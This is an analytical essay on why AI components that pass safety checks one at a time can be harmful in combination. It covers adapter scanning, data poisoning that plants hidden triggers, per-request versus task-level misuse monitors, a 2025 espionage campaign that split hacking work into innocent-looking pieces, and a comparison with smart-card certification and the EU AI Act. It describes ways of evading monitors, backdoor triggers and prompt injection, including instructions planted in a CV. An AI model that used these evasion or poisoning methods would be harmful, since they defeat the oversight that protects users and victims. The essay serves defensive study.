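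Scanning the weights takes less computation than running the model, but it doesn't solve this problem. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a model with 3 billion parameters and trained a program to recognise the bad ones from patterns in their weights. The program made no mistakes on adapters produced by the training method it had learned from, but it rated every adapter made by a different method as healthier than every bad adapter made by the first. The unfamiliar adapters also stopped the model from writing coherent text, so they were not realistic threats, but a scanner that rates such adapters as healthy is of limited use. A scan of one adapter also gives no information about the next one a user will load.

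A deployer has a much smaller task because it needs to test only the combinations of adapters it will run. A company that always loads the same four adapters has one combination to test. If it switches them on and off for different requests, it has 16 possible combinations, including the one with no adapters. It can test all 16 at the strengths it will use, and repeat the tests when an adapter or the base model changes. The tests should include the subject each adapter was trained on, because Zhou and Rodolà's results show that harm can persist on that subject after it has disappeared on others.

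### Screening training data one example at a time

Before training adapters or whole models, companies commonly use a filter, often another language model, to check each training example and remove the harmful ones. This assumes that a dataset is harmless if each example in it is harmless.

Harmless training data can make a model misaligned, even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was right in its context, so a filter would have been correct to approve every example. One dataset encouraged researchers to keep and share their data so that others could reproduce the results. After training, the models more often recommended that companies keep and share customers' private data. The share of their answers to privacy questions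 that were misaligned rose from between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent.

General safety tests barely detected the change, and mixing in general safety data did not reliably help. Adding fifty good examples about privacy did help, but a developer would first have to know that privacy is the problem. The researchers generated each privacy question to resemble a training example, so these rates are probably higher than a typical dataset would produce. They found a similar effect with 391 examples selected from Dolly, a widely used public dataset.

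As well as reading each batch of data, a developer could train a trial model on it before accepting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can fail too. In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Models can pick up a trait from such unrelated data if a copy of the same model produced it, but when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then trained a new model on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users without the German instruction. This model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

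The researchers found the same pattern with other traits. A feature called the trigger, such as Michael's name, marks the suspect data. The percentages below are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Trait | Model | Suspect data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
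| Gives misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads a digit | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The increase in misaligned answers is the most relevant to safety and the smallest. The untrained model already gave such answers 4.3 per cent of the time. Extra training does not explain the results, because Qwen3-8B still gave no German answers after being trained for just as long on the suspect lists alone.

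Clarke and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation. In the suspect data, the task of continuing a list always occurs together with the name Michael, so the data doesn't show which of the two goes with the trait. The model mostly links the trait to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean data has the same task without the trait, so adding it leads the model to link the trait to the name instead.

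A supplier could therefore truthfully certify that it had read every example in a dataset and that a model trained on the dataset had passed the supplier's safety tests. But the certificate would not cover a model that a buyer trains on a mix of that dataset and other data.

### Checking the whole mixture

The buyer has to test a model trained on the full mixture, and the result depends on the prompts. In the misalignment experiment, the suspect examples came with an instruction to do whatever passes the grading. Without that instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time, so an ordinary safety test would have found almost nothing. A similar instruction raised the rate to 9.5 per cent. Testers therefore don't need the exact trigger, but they should try prompts that resemble each source of training data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing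 templates and tags that identify a source before mixing, but they have not tested this.

Testing after training is expensive, so a forecast from the data would be useful. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to predict from 100 examples whether a dataset would cause a particular kind of misbehaviour. On a balanced set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. A system that sampled more widely, judged the dataset as a whole and took account of how common each failure was reached 69.7 per cent. This is accurate enough to choose which datasets to examine more closely, but not to approve one. The system would also find little evidence in datasets made up of lists of numbers. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026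 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### How far the small-model results extend

Clarke and colleagues, like Bakman and colleagues, trained language models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have, so the percentages they report are unlikely to carry over. Even between two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, the number of suspect examples needed to teach the German trait differed several-fold, and Gemma never learned it with a simpler training algorithm. Clarke and colleagues have not tested the initial training of language models, or full fine-tuning (which changes all the weights) of larger ones.

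However, larger models are not necessarily safer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. It did not test whether clean data strengthens the effect, so it is only indirect evidence here.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the rule that harmless datasets stay harmless when mixed, but how often the rule fails in the data companies use is unknown. Clarke and colleagues built their suspect data deliberately, but they describe how the same problem could arise by accident. A developer might train one model on the outputs of several specialised models without noticing that one of them has a fault. The new model might then show the fault only in the faulty model's subject, and a safety test that left out that subject would miss it.

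## Monitoring that judges each request alone

Tests before release can miss harm that appears only in use, so companies that host models also monitor what people do with them. Typically, a second model reads each request or each action by an agent and scores how suspicious it is. If the score reaches a threshold, the service blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer, and otherwise lets it through.

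Here each request is a component, and the task it belongs to is the composite. As with agent skills, the monitor can score every request correctly and the task can still be harmful.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it sees, how often it gives a score, and how it judges what it sees. Request-level monitoring covers one request or action. Task-level monitoring covers the whole task, which may span several conversations, accounts or companies. Most real monitors fall in between, for example by reading only the current conversation.

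### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a hacking group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group had split the work into pieces that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

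Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and says its sustained nature triggered detection. A pattern across many requests therefore gave the group away, though Anthropic did not publish which pattern. Speed is one candidate, because at the peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's web summary first said thousands per second, and the company corrected it a day later.) In the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

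Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks early and to investigate large distributed operations. A better classifier may still judge each request alone, so the other two projects address that weakness more directly.

Outside experts complained that they could not check this account. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces that let other organisations search their own systems for the same attackers. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately with partners. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out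 that this doesn't help organisations that aren't partners, because they can't tell whether they were victims too.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the system around Claude, and that this was the hardest part.

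Anthropic is the only source for the estimate of Claude's share. It is also the only source for the statement that each piece looked legitimate, since it published neither the requests nor its monitors' scores. The second claim is easier to believe because experiments by other researchers support it. Anthropic also gains little from admitting that its checks let the work through, whereas it may gain from presenting its model as powerful.

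### Safe models in combination

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration that testing models one at a time misses ways to misuse them in combination. They paired a leading model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that refuses less, and measured how often the models completed harmful tasks separately and together. On one programming task, a pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3 per cent of the time.

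The leading model received only harmless requests and gave harmless answers, so it would have been correct for a safety test to clear it and for a monitor to let every request through.

The 43 per cent figure is for the pair with the largest gain. Another weak model succeeded about 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with help, and a third reached only 4 per cent with help. The tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 judged the results on this task. Jones and colleagues also did not try hard to get around the leading models' safeguards, and doing so might have worked better than combining models.

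Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the effect in newer models, including GPT-5, on harder questions in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. In January 2026, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) noted that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still did not mention harmful combinations of models.

### How weak evidence adds up

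An illustration with invented numbers shows what a task-level monitor could gain. Suppose that the odds that an account is misusing a model are 1 to 10,000, and that the account sends 20 requests, each 1.5 times likelier under misuse than under honest use. One such request changes the odds only to about 1 to 6,700, which no sensible threshold would flag. If the requests are independent, their factors multiply:

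(1/10,000) × 1.5²⁰ ≈ (1/10,000) × 3,325 ≈ 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 mean a probability of about 25 per cent. This would justify a closer look but not a ban, because three in four such accounts would be honest.

The multiplication is valid only if, both among honest users and among misusers, knowing one request doesn't help predict the next. Real requests rarely meet this condition. Someone whose job is to test a company's defences asks about security all day, so after the first few questions the rest add very little evidence. In the simplest case, the 20 requests fall into groups, and every request in a group repeats the same evidence, so only the number of groups counts.

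| Independent pieces of evidence in the 20 requests | Combined factor | Odds of misuse | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,325 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 58 | 1 to 173 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1 to 1,317 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 6,667 | 0.015% |

A monitor that wrongly treated five pieces of evidence as 20 would overstate the probability by a factor of about 330. To avoid this, its designers have to know which requests honest people tend to make together, which they can learn only by studying honest people's records.

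### What a wider view catches

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts and compared monitors that could flag at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations. When a harmful task was split up within one conversation, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78 per cent of cases, while one that saw the whole conversation caught 96 per cent. The problem Jones and colleagues found is therefore much smaller when one monitor can see all the pieces.

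Showing the monitor the whole conversation did not always help. In another set of transcripts, the agent read a document or email containing hidden instructions, which it obeyed in the harmful cases and ignored in the harmless ones. The same whole-conversation monitor, which judged the overall intent of the text, could not tell the two apart and flagged at least 63 per cent of the harmless conversations. When it instead judged the agent's current action, with the same text in view, it caught 94 per cent of the split tasks and more than 99 per cent of the hidden instructions.

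Timing was a weakness for every monitor. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that achieves the harmful goal. On split tasks, the best monitor raised its first flag inside this window only half the time, and most of the rest came too early. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but the reviewer sees a conversation in which the agent has done nothing wrong yet. With most models, the monitors that judge actions also flagged 28 to 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A single model wrote all the transcripts, so the rates for real users may differ.

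A monitor can also follow one account over many conversations. Brown and colleagues keep each user's most suspicious requests in a small store and have a model read them together. For one model, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The method works only if people keep the same account, and false alarms rise sharply when only a small share of an account's requests are harmful.

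Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, drop the assumption of a stable account. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores the new request together with its conversation.
2. A program turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to group it with similar earlier requests from any account.
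3. If the new request scores high, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from separate sessions, the program gathers the most suspicious ones.
4. A language model reads these together and decides whether to allow the new request.

The researchers hid simulated attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The new monitor caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks while wrongly refusing a request in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, the best standard monitor caught 55 per cent. Both monitors did better with only ten times as many harmless conversations as attacks, and the new monitor's advantage shrinks as that ratio grows. Real services presumably have far more harmless conversations per attack than either test.

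### What task-level monitoring costs

At a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. Raising the threshold reduces this number but lets more attacks through.

Some false alarms come from honest users who behave alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied a different misuse, in which a competitor uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. Anthropic reported one such case with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Khilar's monitor flags groups of accounts whose requests are jointly unusual, and it can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Ordinary users can also form distinctive groups, as when a homework deadline leads hundreds of students to ask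 about the same problem. In one test, harmless groups running a mathematics benchmark from a few accounts set off the alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks.

On real chat records with simulated campaigns added, Khilar's monitor caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, while monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none. But the campaign's accounts made up at least 14 per cent of those monitored, and Khilar found no usable detector when they made up 2.5 per cent or less. Combining the monitor with payment or network records looks more promising. Given 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, the combination could find nearly all the others, although this test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size.

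Waiting for more evidence also has a price. For a steady campaign, Khilar gives the average time to detection with the best possible test as roughly:

weeks ≈ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted false-alarm rate, and D is the average evidence per week, measured as the logarithm of the combined factor. With α at 1 per cent and D at 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks, and halving D doubles the wait. A fast campaign produces more evidence per week, so it can be detected sooner. But Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that, according to Google, some AI-assisted intrusions now take less than six hours, which leaves little time for human review.

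Storage and delay seem manageable. Brown and colleagues compare each new request with summaries of the groups, because comparing it with all earlier requests would be too slow. They report almost no extra delay for about 99 per cent of traffic. The stored data grows in proportion to the number of groups.

Privacy is the harder problem. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and a task-level monitor has to keep those interactions for longer and link them to other people's. A request can be read again because strangers asked something similar. A provider could store only the scores and delete the text, but the language model in the last step would then have nothing to read. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the requests that already look somewhat suspicious, and only for a limited time, although this would miss a task whose pieces all look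 ordinary.

### Tasks that no single company sees

If the 20 independent requests in the illustration are split evenly between two companies, each company calculates a factor of 58 and a probability of about 0.6 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but they give neither company much reason to act. If the companies had combined their requests, they would have calculated a probability of 25 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn more generally of failures between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

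Companies do share some information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company passed intelligence from its investigations to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Sharing findings about a confirmed attacker is much easier to justify than pooling weak suspicions. At odds of 1 to 173, a company that pooled its suspicions would send its competitors information about 173 honest customers for every one who was misusing its model.

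Sharing between providers can't cover models that people run themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers who publish a model's weights cannot tell when someone misuses the model. Morris reports that hackers have installed such models on cloud networks they had broken into, out of reach of commercial monitoring.

The organisation under attack is then in the best position to see the whole task, because an intrusion has to touch its systems whichever models the attackers used. It can search its records for the attackers if someone gives it the indicators of compromise. Publishing these indicators also warns the attackers, which is a reason to share them privately at first. Once the company has shut the operation down, that is only a weak reason to keep them from other possible victims.

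## How certification rules treat products built from certified parts

The makers of bank cards and electronic passports had to deal with certified parts long before AI developers did. One company makes the chip, another writes the operating system, and a third may add the bank's or government's application. The chip can have its own certificate, but the bank needs to know whether the finished card is secure, so European certification bodies wrote rules on how far a card's evaluation may rely on the chip's. Products built on AI models raise a similar problem, which the EU's AI Act solves less fully than those rules do for cards.

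### Certifying a card built on a certified chip

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer writes a security target, which defines the product and lists the security functions it must have. An independent laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. Assurance levels from 1 to 7 indicate how thorough the check was. Most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024).

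At that price, it makes sense to evaluate a chip once and reuse the result for every card that contains it. The procedure for this, composite evaluation, is set out in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018). A chip's protections often work only if the card's software switches them on and configures them correctly, so a certified chip can end up in an insecure card. The card's evaluator therefore has four main tasks:

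1. Confirm that the card combines the evaluated version of the software with the evaluated version of the chip, using the prescribed settings.
2. Compare the two security targets. If the card needs 2,048-bit keys for RSA, a common encryption method, the chip's evaluation must have covered keys of that length.
3. Check that the software's developer met every condition in the chip's user guidance.
4. Test the finished card, including attempts to break into it.

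The card's evaluator receives a confidential report from the chip's evaluator instead of repeating the chip's functional tests. The report covers the attacks the chip's evaluator considered, how well the chip resisted them, and which weaknesses the software has to compensate for. It may be at most 18 months old when the card's evaluator submits its own results. If the card has several certified layers, the limit applies to the oldest report. The certification body can demand a new assessment sooner if attack methods have changed significantly.

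The evaluator has to carry out the composite tasks even if the chip and the software both already have certificates. The first task is to link the certified parts to the card, and the last is to look for harmful interactions.

The successor document, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), keeps the 18-month limit and requires the chip's certificate to be valid. It also says the method can in principle apply to any secure IT product with an independently evaluated component.

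### The flaw in Infineon's certified library

A composite evaluation inherits any mistake in the chip's evaluation. In October 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, described a serious flaw in the library for generating RSA keys that the German company Infineon supplied with its chips. An RSA key's security depends on two secret prime numbers, and the library chose them from far too few candidates. For a 512-bit key, for example, it chose each prime from about 2⁹⁹ candidates instead of roughly 2²⁵⁶.

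An attacker could therefore calculate the secret key from the public one. For a 2,048-bit key, the length used in many identity cards, this would take at most 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores.

The flaw dated from 2012 or earlier, and the library containing it was in devices certified at level 5 or above. Infineon had submitted the library for certification as compiled code, without the source. Nemec and colleagues had even less to work with. They studied only keys that the chips had generated, and found the flaw through an odd statistical pattern in them. The evaluators could have found it the same way if they had thought to look for it.

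The chip's evaluation covered the library but missed the flaw, so the assurance itself was wrong, unlike in most cases where an accurate document misleads people. A card's evaluator could have confirmed the right version, the right key length and full compliance with the guidance, and still approved a card with weak keys.

The flaw affected about 800,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to log in and sign documents with nearly 5,000 public and private services. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable keys for 55 per cent of the 130,152 citizens they sampled. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) describes the danger of impersonation as theoretical, and says that the vendors and the international warning system failed to alert Estonia, which learned of the flaw from the researchers. According to IT Pro's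 *Ex-Estonian president*, former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves claimed that Infineon had known about the flaw since February 2017, and that neither it nor Gemalto, which made the cards, had told the government.

Officials at first planned to update the cards from November without suspending anything. On 3 November, however, they blocked the affected cards, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Cardholders could renew their key certificates online, and the cards contained other cryptographic libraries to switch to. The authority says the damage would have been much more severe without those libraries.

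The composite rules include a procedure for reporting faults. A card evaluator who finds a fault in the chip must tell the certification body responsible for the card, which then contacts the certification body for the chip. But this procedure is for evaluators and certification bodies, and Estonia, which needed a warning, was the buyer.

### How far a weakness can spread

To find out how many products depend on the same parts, Janovsky and colleagues collected the documents of all 5,394 products certified under the Common Criteria by November 2023. A program searched them for references to other certificates and found 2,712. The researchers classified 400 by hand and trained a model to sort the rest into references to reused components and references to earlier versions of the same product. They expect the model to be right about 90 per cent of the time.

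About 62 per cent of smart-card products reuse another certified component. The ten most widely used products, all of them chips, support 23 per cent of smart cards with valid certificates. The most widely used is an Infineon chip with the flawed library, and 77 products refer to that chip directly or through another product.

A product can reference a flawed component without inheriting the flaw, because it may not use the faulty function. Janovsky and colleagues therefore examined 15 groups of connected products by hand. In 69 per cent of the 245 references they checked, the product contained the whole component, so they expect a critical flaw in one of these chips to reach most of its group. They left out the largest group, which had 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

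The study also found that 1 per cent of Dutch composite evaluations relied on a certificate older than the 18-month limit, compared with 19 per cent of French and 23 per cent of German ones. The French figure falls to 4 per cent for certificates issued since 2020. The real number of violations may be lower, because a certification body can confirm an old result without publishing a new certificate.

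Certificates with a narrow scope are harder to count. Some vendors responded to a newly discovered weakness by reducing what their certificate covered instead of fixing the product. The evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that its network interface was secure. That interface is the most obvious way to attack such a camera, and a buyer who looked only for a certificate would have missed the assumption.

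These findings are a reason to be wary of dependencies and also to record them. When a chip turns out to be faulty, the references show which certified products to examine first. A similar record for AI would list which products use a given model.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system built with it. Its strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under their own name.

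*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left model providers' duties in force. The dates below are from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) and, for models, Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Who | Main duties | Articles | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
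| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and assess the system before release | 8 to 17 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if it is a safety component of a regulated product |
| Organisation that uses the system | Follow the instructions, supervise the system and monitor how it works | 26 | The same dates as for the system |

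Article 53 requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and training data. It does not list safety test results. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

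Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The amended Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes and to give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. If it has, the new provider could have all the duties without the information it needs to carry them out. The exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot to screen job applicants, but it also gives every vendor a reason to state that its system is not for high-risk use.

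In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that further trains a model becomes the provider of the modified model if this training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training an adapter normally takes far less. For example, training an adapter on 10 million tokens takes roughly a millionth of the computation used to train the original model on 15 trillion.

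### A system for screening job applicants

Suppose a recruitment company licenses a documented model and adds an adapter trained on its past hiring decisions, a tool that searches the web for each applicant, and a filter that rejects any application with a career gap of more than a year. It sells the result to employers under its own name.

Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Systems that perform only minor tasks are exempt unless they profile people, as this one does. The company is therefore the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess all of it. The employers are the system's users. The model's developer remains responsible for documenting the model, because the adapter is too small to shift that duty to the company.

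The model's documentation is useful in some parts of the assessment and irrelevant in others:

- For the base model, it can describe the training data, the languages the model handles well and its known weaknesses. It can't show how well the model ranks applicants for a nursing job.
- For the adapter, it may explain how to attach one. The company has to check whether past decisions taught the adapter to favour certain applicants, and test the model again with the adapter loaded.
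- For the search tool, it can explain how the model calls outside software. The company has to find out how often the tool returns a different person with the same name, or brings in details about an applicant's health.
- For the filter, it contributes nothing, because the developer has never seen the filter.

An invented example shows why the company has to test the parts together. Suppose that tests find the model recommends 40 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. The filter doesn't look at anyone's sex, but it rejects 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. If the model still recommends 40 per cent of those who remain, the system selects:

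Women: 0.70 × 0.40 = 28 per cent

Men: 0.90 × 0.40 = 36 per cent

The test result for the model is still correct, but the system now selects women less often.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, and no outsider has to check the assessment before they sell the system. By contrast, an independent laboratory tests smart cards. The EU's AI Office oversees the underlying model, while a national authority oversees the recruitment system. The AI Office oversees both only in certain cases, mainly when they come from the same corporate group.

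The company can ask the model's developer for more than Annex XII requires. Article 25(4) obliges the company and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs. But a small recruitment company will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. If it downloads an open-source model, it may never have dealt with the developer. The article exempts other open-source components but not general-purpose models, so the two would still need a written agreement, and it is unclear how they would reach one in practice.

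### The Illinois audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York don't require audits, and that Illinois also has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

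According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer meets the act's requirements for a safety framework. The framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and governs itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reads the law as requiring developers to show that these processes work as intended. An auditor might therefore ask for evidence that the developer ran the tests it promised before a release. This goes beyond checking that a document exists, but the audit still examines an organisation, like the SOC 2 examination of LiteLLM's maker, and does not test each deployed product.

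The recruitment system would fall outside these audits because unfair hiring is not a catastrophic risk. Some harm caused by a model together with other software may also fall outside them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the act excludes such harm if the model "did not materially contribute". The exclusion is reasonable when the other software did all the damage, but it is harder to apply when a model gives only harmless answers that help a weaker model complete a harmful task, as in the experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt.

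Developers must also publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These reports keep up with releases better than a yearly audit does, but developers write them themselves.

### Which smart-card rules could work for AI

The version check would be the easiest rule to adopt, because a company can record hashes of the weights, adapter, filter and settings it tested. For a hosted model, the developer would also have to offer a fixed version that the company can verify.

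Conditions of use would also transfer well to AI. A chip's guidance has to be specific enough for a software developer to check compliance with each point. A model's developer could likewise state the conditions behind each safety result, for example that it holds with a particular system prompt and no adapter. The recruitment company would then know that the result no longer applied to its system. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden purposes, so it doesn't provide this information.

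The confidential report on attempted attacks may be even more useful for AI than for chips. A developer has good reasons not to publish the prompts that defeat its safeguards, but whoever tests the finished product needs to know about them. The amended AI Act partly meets this need by requiring original providers to disclose known failure modes, but only when another company takes over as provider and the exemption doesn't apply.

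The smart-card rule that requires independent testing of the finished product is the most valuable and the most expensive. A card maker can spread the cost of several hundred thousand euros over millions of cards, but a recruitment company with 20 customers can't. It would be sensible to require this testing first for AI systems that many organisations use, and for uses where a mistake is hard to reverse.

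Frequent updates are a more fundamental obstacle. If the recruitment company changes its system prompt every week, the prompt will have gone through 78 versions by the time a report expires after 18 months. The Common Criteria have a lighter procedure for minor changes, which works because an evaluator can usually tell what a change to a card affects. But a small change to a language model can have large effects. Clarke and colleagues, for instance, found that adding ordinary lists of numbers to training data brought out a hidden trait.

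Reassessment triggered by events would suit AI better than reassessment on fixed dates. Smart-card certification bodies can already demand a new assessment when a new method of attack appears, and an AI rule could add a new model version or a new tool to the list of triggers. Smaller changes could be handled as in the AI Act, where a change that the provider planned for in its initial assessment does not count as a substantial modification. The provider could therefore define in advance which prompts it may change and which automatic tests every new version must pass. This would be cheap, but its value would depend almost entirely on the quality of the tests.

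The other obstacle is that no specification fixes how a model behaves. An evaluator can compare two security targets because they list functions with definite parameters. If a card doesn't use one of the chip's encryption functions, the evaluator can leave that function out of the card's assessment. The recruitment company can't set aside the model's unused abilities, because an applicant could put an instruction in a CV to search for something else or give the highest score. Fair judgment of applicants also has no specified parameter, so the evaluator has to estimate error rates from a sample of applications, and the estimates hold only for similar applicants.

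Evaluators can check a smart card against a specification and supplement that check with a statistical study like the one that exposed Infineon's weak keys, but they would have to judge the recruitment system mainly by testing large numbers of its outputs.
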